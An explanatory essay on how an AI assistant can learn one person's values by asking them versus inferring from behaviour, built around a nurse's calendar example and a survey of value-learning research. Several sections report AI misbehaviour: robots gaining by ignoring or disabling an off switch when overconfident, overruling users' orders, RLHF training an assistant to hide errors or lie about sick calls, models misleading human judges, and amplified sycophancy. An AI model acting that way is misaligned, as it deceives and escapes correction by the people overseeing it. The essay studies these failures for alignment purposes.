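# Learning a person's values by asking them or by modelling their psychology: what each can and cannot recover

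## What it means to learn a person's values, and from what evidence

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how a system can find out what people care about, so that it can act for them without anyone first writing all of it down. Much of this research concerns whole populations. A narrower problem is how a system that acts for one person, for example by keeping their calendar or spending their money, can fit that person's values. Such a system can ask the person and take their feedback. It can also use a model of how people decide to infer what the person wanted from what they have done. The two methods can give different answers.

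Suppose Ana, a nurse, lets an AI assistant manage her calendar. She tells it that visiting her father matters more to her than extra pay, yet she worked 16 of her last 20 free Saturdays and visited him on the other 4. There are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. Ana may value the pay more, despite what she says, in which case the assistant should accept the shifts. She may value the visits more but give in when her manager calls on Saturday morning because the ward is short of staff. In that case, the assistant could decline on Thursday, before the manager calls. Or she may value the visits more but wrongly believe she needs the extra money for rent, in which case the assistant should show her the bank balance.

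Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. In one example, an imaginary diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that attributes every odd choice to random noise infers that the diner likes doughnuts. Theirs allowed for temptation, which grows as the diner nears the shop, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That is not far above even odds, and it depends on the program's assumptions, rising if the program starts from a lower probability of random noise. In another example, the program allowed for false belief, since the diner may not know that a noodle shop is closed. The researchers also showed similar walks to 120 people who had already seen the diner favour the café. Those people rated temptation, and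 the effort to avoid it, as the most plausible explanations, so the program interprets choices in a way that is at least close to how people ordinarily do.

### Values, preferences and decision models

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) adopts his account and separates values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true, and from preferences, which concern what a person picks over something else. A value's importance is relative to that of the person's other values. In an example from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay. They may care about both the career and the relationship, and how they rank the two helps guide their choice.

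Schwartz's values are very general, which limits their use to an assistant. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that two people can argue from the same value and still disagree about a polluting factory, one defending it because it brings the community jobs and the other attacking it because pollution harms the community. An assistant that knew only that Ana ranks benevolence high would know little about how she wants to spend her Saturdays. It needs her value content, meaning the particular things she cares about, how much each matters relative to the others, and where each applies. For example, her father may matter more to her than extra pay in an ordinary month, but not in a month when the car breaks down.

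A preference ranks one option above another in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Ana's stated preference is what she says she prefers, and her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she prefers, assuming she chooses what she wants. Neither shows why she prefers it. Ana may prefer visiting her father to working a shift because he is lonely or because she enjoys his company. Only in the first case will the visits matter less once he moves in with her brother, but the preference looks the same in both. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue on similar grounds that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of what people value, and add that some values may have no common scale on which to rank them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*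 (2026) makes the same criticism of developers who train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on preference data as a substitute for values.

To make a person's values something a machine can compute with, engineers usually represent them as a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number that is higher when the outcome is better for the person. A reward function produces behaviour only in combination with a decision model, an account of how the person gets from values and beliefs to choices, including mistaken ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision model a planner and write p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function, and π is the policy, or what the person does in every situation. The assistant observes part of π and tries to infer R.

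An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a shift is worth 2 to Ana and a visit 1, and she picks the better option except for a random slip on one Saturday in five. Over 20 Saturdays, we would expect 16 shifts and 4 visits. We would see the same record if the visit were worth 2 and the shift 1, but she said yes whenever the manager called, which happened on 16 Saturdays. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who could predict Ana perfectly would face this ambiguity.

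The technical work on the problem started from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out how to extract a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour was optimal, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that a system should consider many possible sets of values at once, each with a probability that depends on what the system has observed. The discussion forum LessWrong traces value learning to that proposal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) recast the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, which the robot does not know at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short video clips and fitted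 a reward function to their judgements. Language models later made it possible for a system to question people in conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people texted a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, and a language model inferred their values from the logs.

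### Four kinds of evidence

Conversation is the most flexible source of evidence, because Ana can talk about situations that have never come up and give her reasons. But what people volunteer is often ambiguous. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or might want a better serve, and a follow-up question can settle which. Drawing out a person's values through questions, comparisons or conversation is called elicitation.

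Feedback is a person's reaction to something the system did or proposed: a rating, a comparison or a correction. When the assistant drafts a calendar for next month and Ana strikes out a shift, she only needs to recognise what she wants, which is easier than describing it or doing it herself. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, although it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip by hand. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. However, these quick judgements don't include reasons. Ana might have struck out the shift because of her father or because of a colleague she cannot stand.

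The behavioural record, which includes the rota, the phone log and the bank statements, shows what Ana has done. It requires no effort from her and does not depend on her describing herself accurately. However, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that choices give reliable information only about situations people have met. Emergencies are rare but may matter a great deal. If Ana's father has never been in hospital, a record of 20 Saturdays contains no direct evidence of what she would drop if he were.

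General psychological knowledge is about people at large, and the assistant has to apply it to Ana. Evans and colleagues build one such regularity into their program, hyperbolic discounting, which is a bias towards whatever is close in time. A person with this bias takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such knowledge changes how much the assistant can infer from the facts about Ana. If people tend to give way to requests made on the spot, 16 shifts that she accepted by phone the same morning are weaker evidence of her values than 16 shifts that she booked a month ahead.

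In practice the sources overlap. The chat logs that Yun and colleagues used averaged about 159 messages per person, full of what people had done that day and how they felt about it. When Ana complains in a message that she worked yet another Saturday, the message is both conversation and a record of her behaviour in her own words.

### What counts as getting it right

An assistant could use all of this evidence and still aim at the wrong thing. Gabriel separates six things that an AI system might follow, and Ana's case shows how they differ. Following her instructions means doing literally what she typed. If she once wrote "accept every Saturday shift", the assistant keeps accepting them indefinitely. Following her expressed intentions means understanding that she meant only until the car was paid off. This is better, but an intention can rest on a mistake. If she is wrong about the rent,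 the assistant will act on her error.

An assistant that followed Ana's revealed preferences would book shifts on four Saturdays in five. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and that people with few opportunities may come to want less than they otherwise would. He next considers ideal preferences, which are what Ana would want if she were rational and informed. Using these would remove the mistake about rent, but someone would have to correct her observed preferences on some basis other than observation.

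The remaining two, interests and values, go beyond what Ana wants. Her interests are what is objectively good for her, which might include sleeping through Saturday even though she never asked to. Values, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it, so they include the claims of other people, such as the patients on a short-staffed ward. This sense is broader than value content, which covers only what Ana cares about.

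For an assistant that serves one person, much of the confusion is between three targets: what Ana will choose next, what she would say now, and what she would endorse (accept as her own) after reflection. Her next choice is the easiest to check, because it can be observed on Saturday. If her habits hold, the guess that she will work is right about four times in five, and one can make that guess without knowing why she works. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values. Short compromises can mislead in a similar way. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but follows a manager's instruction to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. Anyone who learned the employee's values from that episode alone would probably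 rank honesty too low.

Researchers can also check quickly whether a system anticipates what a person would say. Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 on whether it could predict which articles people would say they wanted to read, and when, if ever, people would call it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Yun and colleagues compared their model's estimates with a 57-item values questionnaire and found moderate agreement, with too much weight on self-direction and too little on tradition. Thirteen of their 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but that reflects how the system came across more than how accurate it was. Ana's assistant could score perfectly on a test of what she would say by learning that she will say "my father", and still be wrong about what she does on most Saturdays. Knowing what sort of person someone is also doesn't guarantee knowing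 what they will decide. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) found that interview transcripts helped a language model recover people's personality type but not their value-laden decisions.

Endorsement is harder to test, because no single Saturday or answer settles it. Suppose Ana reviews her bank statements and the count of 16 to 4. She might hold to what she said and ask the assistant to block the manager's calls. Or she might admit that she likes the ward, that four visits were enough for both her and her father, and that she had been naming him out of duty. The result could depend on which facts she saw, how long she took and who was in the room. To judge whether a system predicted her considered view correctly, someone must first decide what counts as proper consideration, and Ana may have her own opinion about that.

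## The case for asking the person

Ana says her father matters more to her than extra pay, but her rota suggests otherwise. Many researchers think the assistant should ask her about this before it acts. Some of their arguments are about accuracy, so a better predictive model would weaken them. Their other arguments would hold even if the assistant could already guess her answer.

### Information that no record holds

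Ana could explain in a few minutes several things that her rota doesn't show. It shows that she worked 16 Saturdays, but not whether she regrets any of them, or that she took one shift only because a colleague's child was ill. It also contains nothing about choices she has yet to face, such as whether to move her father into her flat.

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) base their case against relying on behavioural data largely on the gap between how people behave and how they want to behave. They discuss support agents, programs that help people change their habits, for example by exercising more. Someone who installs one wants to change their behaviour, so a model fitted to their past behaviour learns the habits they are trying to leave. If Ana wants to take up swimming, for instance, the data on her past behaviour won't include any swimming.

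Chen and colleagues instead propose a conversation that either side can start when the agent's support no longer suits the user. In their example, a user named John has tired of the exercise schedule he once asked for. A program that had only a record of missed sessions might conclude that he had lost interest in exercise. When the agent asks, John says he is still motivated but wants more variety, including swimming. They can discuss just the schedule or also the values behind it, and knowing those values helps the agent with later decisions. Chen and colleagues also consider advice that suits a person by accident. Ana's assistant might keep a Saturday free because it wrongly infers that she is tired, and she wouldn't object until a week when she was rested and wanted the shift.

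This argument is strongest where people want to change, as users of support agents do by definition. It is weaker for routine preferences, such as someone's usual coffee order.

### Misreadings can be caught early

In conversation, the assistant can state its interpretation and Ana can reject it before the assistant acts on it. If it proposes to refuse all Saturday shifts, she can reply that she wants the ones in December because the ward pays double then. A model fitted to her rota could lead to the same mistake, and nobody would find out until she noticed that she had earned less.

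Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system around this step. In one of their two studies, 21 people taught a simulated farm worker to be respectful. They watched it move around a grid of four orchards and explained in a few sentences whether it had behaved well. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, guessed what their judgements depended on, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up rubbish. Participants could correct the guess and explain the clips again. In the other study, nine people were asked about ethical decisions by self-driving cars. Definitions of good behaviour varied widely, and the system captured each person's significantly more accurately than the baseline systems. The studies were small and used simplified settings,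 but they show that correction can work with people who have no technical training.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that an assistant can also act without asking first and let the user object. When corrections were easy to make, their system often found no benefit in asking first. If Ana can cancel a shift with one text, for example, the assistant may as well book it provisionally. The case for asking beforehand is therefore stronger when a mistake is hard to undo.

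### A sincere answer partly settles the matter

So far we have treated Ana as a witness with a good view of the facts. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people's relation to their own minds is different in kind from a witness's relation to the facts. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain looks at the sky, answering a question about their own mind by answering one about the world. Moran calls this transparency. An avowal is a statement about one's own attitude that a person reaches in this way, by considering the reasons for the attitude.

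Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis. She accepts the analyst's evidence that she believes someone betrayed her, but when she considers whether he did, she doesn't conclude that he did. She can report the belief but not avow it, and she knows about it only as a well-informed stranger might. Moran attributes first-person authority, the special standing of people's statements about their own minds, to their responsibility for making up their own minds. On his account, it owes little to having a better view of what is inside.

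Moran applies this to attitudes that respond to reasons, which include many desires but exclude sensations. If someone asks Ana whether visits matter more to her than pay, she can think about her father and her rent and come to a view. Her answer is then partly a decision about what will count for her. The 16 shifts are still relevant, but they don't by themselves refute what she said, because they may show that she is failing to live by her values.

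Quassim Cassam (2014), in *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, objects that this account suits perfectly rational beings better than it suits people. What someone has reason to want can differ from what they do want, so working out the first is not a reliable way to discover the second. Ana might sincerely conclude that her father deserves her Saturdays and still feel relieved whenever the ward calls. She would learn of her relief by noticing it, much as a friend would. Moran can reply that she is then estranged from one of her own desires, and that her avowal still expresses her commitment. That seems right, but an assistant also needs to know how much pay Ana would give up for one visit. An avowal can commit her to putting visits above pay, but it is harder to see how it could determine that amount.

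### Being asked respects the person and lets them refuse

Suppose the assistant correctly infers that Ana wants fewer shifts, and blocks her manager's calls without telling her. She gets the result she would have chosen without having made the choice. Asking her first would let her refuse the plan, or decline to talk about the subject at all, since she may not want to discuss her father with software. If the assistant infers the same things from her phone log, she can't do either. Chen and colleagues connect this to manipulation, citing the philosopher Marijn Sax's warning that companies can use data-driven personalisation to steer users towards the company's ends. Manipulation of this kind bypasses the decision-making that an open conversation would engage.

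However, people don't always feel respected when a machine questions them. Chen and colleagues showed 13 adults, in two focus groups, scripted conversations about diet and exercise. Participants tended to find questions about their values confusing or annoying, and one said that being asked to weigh health against comfort made them feel guilty. Participants often asked why the system couldn't just learn from their behaviour. One wanted it to check before every workout, while another wanted it to reschedule workouts without asking. The researchers suggest that people face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support, because a system that neither tracks them nor asks them anything will struggle to support them correctly.

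The participants were young, averaging 26 years old, and were reacting to fictional users. The study also didn't test whether dialogue gives a more accurate picture of someone's values than behavioural data does. It does suggest that respecting people includes letting them decide how often they are asked. If Ana tells the assistant to handle her calendar without checking, asking her more questions would go against her wishes.

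### Why an uncertain system gains by asking

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports asking on grounds of self-interest. It describes a game in which the robot is rewarded for whatever the human finds rewarding, which depends on a value θ chosen at random at the start. Both players know how likely each possible θ is, but only the human sees the actual one. They can observe each other's actions, so both do better if the human acts in ways that help the robot learn θ.

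"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. If she did that with the robot watching, it would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

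People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to communicate with it, sometimes by acting differently than they otherwise would. The paper treats questions as part of the same exchange, such as a robot asking what a button on the coffee machine is for. Ana's old rotas lack this advantage because she wasn't trying to tell the assistant anything when she accepted those shifts.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot gains by deferring. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human allow or stop it. If U is what the plan is worth to her, and π(U) is the probability that she allows it, the robot's gain from waiting is:

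Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over what the robot believes U might be, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose Ana's assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a Saturday shift is worth 2 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Accepting without asking is worth 0.5 on average, and declining is worth 0. If the assistant asks and she always answers correctly, it avoids the bad shifts and the average rises to 1.4. Asking is still better than accepting without asking if she answers wrongly less than about 39% of the time, whether the shift is good or bad for her.

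This calculation ignores the burden of interrupting her. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. However, a language model played the users, and its instructions included what the user wanted, which real people don't always know.

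### When the system is confident and wrong

The incentive to ask depends on the system's uncertainty. Suppose the assistant becomes 95% sure that the shift is good for Ana. Accepting at once is worth 1.75, and a perfect answer from her would raise that only to 1.9. If she is wrong more than about 7% of the time, asking is worse than accepting at once. If the assistant is certain, any chance of error on her part is a reason to ignore her. These results hold whether or not the assistant's confidence is justified.

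Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They note that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting them and then deciding for itself. Their result therefore doesn't show that Ana's answer is better evidence than her bank statements.

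Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders and then decide whether to follow them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her preferences is accurate. But in simulations where the model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did far less damage. If Ana's assistant has no way to represent her dislike of one colleague, it may treat her refusals to work with him as mistakes and overrule them. Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey for an initial period, check whether its model can account for the orders, and keep obeying if it can't.

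In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a safeguard against only some errors leaves a system exposed to the others. If the system's reward function or starting probabilities are wrong, it may have no incentive to follow even an instruction to shut down, and what the human says may not make its beliefs more accurate. He wants shutdown to depend on a small, verified component, so that it works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

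Common ways of building language models also seem to make them less likely to ask. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that training models to give highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

The remaining assumptions are about the human. The original game assumes that she knows θ, and its best solutions require the two players to coordinate their strategies in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption that she acts rationally but still assumed that she knows the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption and keeps the shared starting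 probabilities. *AssistanceZero* adds that the robot needs a model of how people respond to it, and that the models in earlier work can differ significantly from real behaviour. So an assistant that asks Ana what she values still needs a decision model to work out what her answers mean.

### Mistaken, insincere and unsure answers

Supporters of asking concede that people can be mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. Adults make mistakes too. Ana may be wrong about the rent, or about why she says yes to her manager. How often people misjudge their own reasons is a question for experiments. Chen and colleagues accept that what a user wants now may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and they don't decide which an agent should follow.

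People can also be insincere. Ana might name her father because it sounds better than naming money, especially if her manager could read the transcript. Insincerity is a more serious problem than an ordinary mistake because Moran's argument applies only to sincere avowals. An answer Ana gives just to be polite doesn't settle what she values.

Finally, people can be unsure. Blair and colleagues point out that someone may easily name a value and still struggle to say what it requires in a particular case. If Ana has never decided how her father's company compares with a month's extra pay, there may not yet be a θ for her to see. Asking could still help her decide, but her answer might then depend on how the assistant phrased the question.

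## How systems learn values from dialogue and feedback

The simplest question an assistant can ask Ana is which of two options she prefers. Christiano and colleagues built reward functions from answers like these, and developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and engineers fit a reward function to their choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Other systems choose their questions more carefully, or hold a conversation and store what the person says as text.

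### What a comparison tells the learner

To turn choices into numbers, most of these systems use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are what the two options are worth to the person, and exp is the exponential function. If the options are worth the same, the probability is 50%. If a visit to her father is worth 2 to Ana and a shift is worth 1, she picks the visit 73% of the time. A difference in worth of 2 raises that to 88%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. The formula assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

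Suppose the assistant assigns a 50% probability to a visit being worth 1 more to Ana than a shift, and 50% to it being worth 1 less. If she picks the visit, the probability that it is worth more to her rises to 73%. Two more answers like that would raise it to 95%, if she considers the question afresh each time.

The learner can infer little about the size of the gap from a single choice, so it looks at how often she chooses the other way. Doing so 27 times in 100 suggests a gap of 1, and 12 times in 100 suggests a gap of 2. The gap is therefore hard to measure when a person always makes the same choice. If Ana picks her father every time, she may value the visits slightly more than the shifts or enormously more. The assistant can get round this by varying the pay. If she turns down a shift that pays £200 but accepts one that pays £300, she has put a rough price on a visit, which she might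 have found difficult to state if asked directly.

However, a comparison does not show why someone made a choice. Suppose Ana's choices show that a visit scores 1 higher than a shift. She may value her father's company that much more than the pay, or she may value the two equally and choose the visit to avoid the colleague she cannot stand. The formula gives the same numbers in both cases. But on a Saturday when the colleague is on leave, the first explanation still gives a 73% chance of a visit, while the second gives 50%. More comparisons could separate the two explanations, but only if someone had thought to include the colleague in the model.

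*Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems that recommend products and films waste the evidence in users' comments. In one of its examples, a user keeps disliking horror films but comments that the problem is the jump scares, and that psychological horror would be fine. A system that learns only from the dislikes may stop suggesting horror altogether. The paper sets out a research agenda and argues from examples, so it doesn't establish how much comments would help.

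The learner also needs an assumption about what people are judging. When people compare clips of behaviour, researchers usually assume that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains any damage, so adding up rewards favours the first, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

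Knox and colleagues propose that people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available decisions, which they call regret. They prove that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to do so, for instance when people choose without random errors. Regret also predicted people's actual comparisons in a simple grid game better than summed rewards did. If Ana rejects a draft week because it would leave her exhausted for an exam the following Monday, an assistant that counts only what happens within the week will conclude that she dislikes something in the week itself.

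People's preferences also depend on what they think the system can do, which *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study. The paper describes a rater who prefers a path that is better only if the system follows it without error. A more error-prone system that learned from this preference could fail badly.

Finally, people's answers can be inconsistent. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard reward learning treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. But if Ana accepts shifts when she is rested and refuses them after a run of night shifts, her answers follow a pattern that treating them as noise would hide. Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies,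 identical content received scores across the whole scale. People may not even recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 91% of secretly swapped choices went unnoticed.

### Feedback on what the person can see

So far, Ana has known what she was comparing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier result about this case. If a person sees everything that happened and chooses as the formula describes, enough comparisons determine the value of every course of events up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the system should do. The paper then considers a person who sees only part of what happened.

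In one example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so when the log doesn't mention the installation, the person cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the error. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to them than a visible one, and training on their comparisons produces an assistant that hides errors.

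The same could happen with Ana's calendar. Suppose the assistant reports only that Saturday is free. It may have arranged a swap with a colleague, which is worth 2 to her, or told the ward that she was ill, which is worth −3. Failing to free the day is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it lied, the report looks worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 to her. Training on her feedback would reward the lie as if it were worth 1.5, which is more than 0, so the assistant would lie whenever it couldn't arrange a swap.

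Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which the same events always look the same to the person. Suppose one assistant is the best possible according to such feedback but not in fact, and another is truly the best but would not have been selected by the feedback. Compared with the second, the first must make the person overestimate how well it has done (deceptive inflation), give up something of real value to stop the person underestimating it (overjustification), or do both. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

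One remedy is to build the person's limited view into the model. Lang and colleagues show that this helps but may not be enough. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana puts the chance of a lie at 10%. If x is the value of a swap and y the value of a lie, the assistant can learn from her feedback only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.5. The true values, x = 2 and y = −3, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 1 and y = 6, which would make lying the better option. Asking her to compare the same reports again would not help, because her answers depend only on the average. In four small simulated tests where ordinary training failed, allowing for the limited view led to the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

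Later in 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, reported a similar problem with human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge it. After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. When the reward function was fitted to judgements on this task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had begun to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Nothing in the training was designed to make the model mislead anyone, though the model was small for its time.

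One response is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot that could see product details they couldn't. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards, with a regret rate of 64%. One trained on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%.

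Language models acted as the raters during training, and the outcomes, such as whether a television had the right resolution, were easy to check. At the end of a month, Ana could easily see what she had earned and how often she had seen her father. She would still have to judge whether the month was good, but no longer have to predict how it would turn out.

Raters may also reward a system for agreeing with them, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their analysis, the standard training objective multiplies the chance of each reply by exp(β × r), then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards. Suppose a model endorses Ana's mistaken belief about the rent 30% of the time, and endorsing it scores 1 point more than correcting her. After training, the model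 endorses it 54% of the time if β is 1, and 76% of the time if β is 2. The training amplifies a bias that was already in the ratings, but it has much less effect on a model that almost never endorsed the mistake before training.

The bias in the ratings is uneven, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the effect varied in size between collections, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. So when a system agrees with Ana, it may have picked up a bias from the ratings, or she may be right.

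### Choosing which question to ask

Since every question takes some of Ana's time, it makes sense to ask the ones that tell the assistant most. Expected information gain measures how much an answer will reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If one of two possibilities has probability p, the uncertainty is:

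H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the assistant considers two explanations for Ana's record equally likely. Either she values the pay more, or she values the visits more but gives in when her manager calls. The assistant could ask whether she would have signed up for last Saturday's shift if nobody had called. Say she would answer yes with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. Either answer would then leave the assistant 90% sure of one explanation, reducing its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits.

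If the assistant asks whether she enjoys her job, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4. Either answer leaves the assistant only 60% sure, a gain of 0.03 bits. To become 90% sure, it would need six such independent answers, all pointing the same way. The earlier comparison between a visit and a shift falls between the two, at 0.16 bits.

These figures depend on the explanations the assistant started with. If Ana works Saturdays because she is lonely and likes the company on the ward, she would say she'd have signed up anyway, and the assistant would become 90% sure that she works them for the money. The figures also assume that she answers candidly. And a large gain isn't always useful, because the best action might be the same under both explanations. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this last problem by judging each question on how much it should improve the assistant's decisions.

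A method that needs less computation is to ask about whichever case the system finds hardest to predict. This often finds informative questions, but it can fail when the person is undecided. If Ana is so torn about working on Christmas Day that she would say yes half the time under either explanation, her answer is as hard to predict as possible, but it would not help the assistant tell the explanations apart.

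### Building a reward function from a conversation

Expected information gain is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions but much harder for open questions, which Ana can answer however she likes. Language models can ask open questions anyway. Li and colleagues tested an early example, an interview conducted by GPT-4.

Blair and colleagues extended this to judging behaviour, such as that of their simulated farm worker. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, sorts more than 1,000 clips into groups of similar ones and shows the person one typical clip from each, so that a handful of clips covers a wide range of behaviour. After the person has explained their verdicts and responded to the system's guesses and suggestions, the system finds the unseen clip for which its prediction of the person's verdict is least certain, and asks about it.

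The resulting reward function is a set of written instructions for a language model. They include a description of the setting, what the person said in the conversation, and a text version of the clip to be judged. The model reasons about the clip and gives it a 1 if the behaviour fits what the person wants and a 0 if it doesn't. The instructions keep the person's reasons, which a comparison would lose.

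Blair and colleagues had each participant judge 50 further cases and held back 20 to test the system. In the farm study, the system's average accuracy was 68%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version that used only what people had said before they reflected on the system's suggestions scored 59%. In the study of self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. The simpler version drew on only part of each conversation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reflection and how much from having more information.

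The researchers also trained an ordinary neural network for each person on 30 of that person's judgements. These networks scored 59% in the farm study, where the conversation did better, and 79% in the car study, where the conversation scored 65%. They probably also took less of people's time, since participants judged all 50 cases in about 12 minutes and completed the conversation in about 18.

The likely explanation is that the networks in the car study received a list of details about each dilemma, such as who was at risk and whether they were crossing legally, and these were largely what people cared about. Personal networks that worked from pictures scored only 67%. In the farm study, the networks received the position of everything on the grid, but participants cared about things like whether the worker picked up rubbish before taking an apple, or entered a neighbour's orchard only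 after the neighbour had entered theirs. Blair and colleagues counted 12 such considerations, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Judgements alone can work well when someone has already listed what matters, and a conversation can help to make that list.

Even in the farm study, the system was wrong roughly a third of the time. Blair and colleagues did not train a worker with the reward functions they built, so it is unclear how much these errors would affect the worker's behaviour.

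### Keeping values in words

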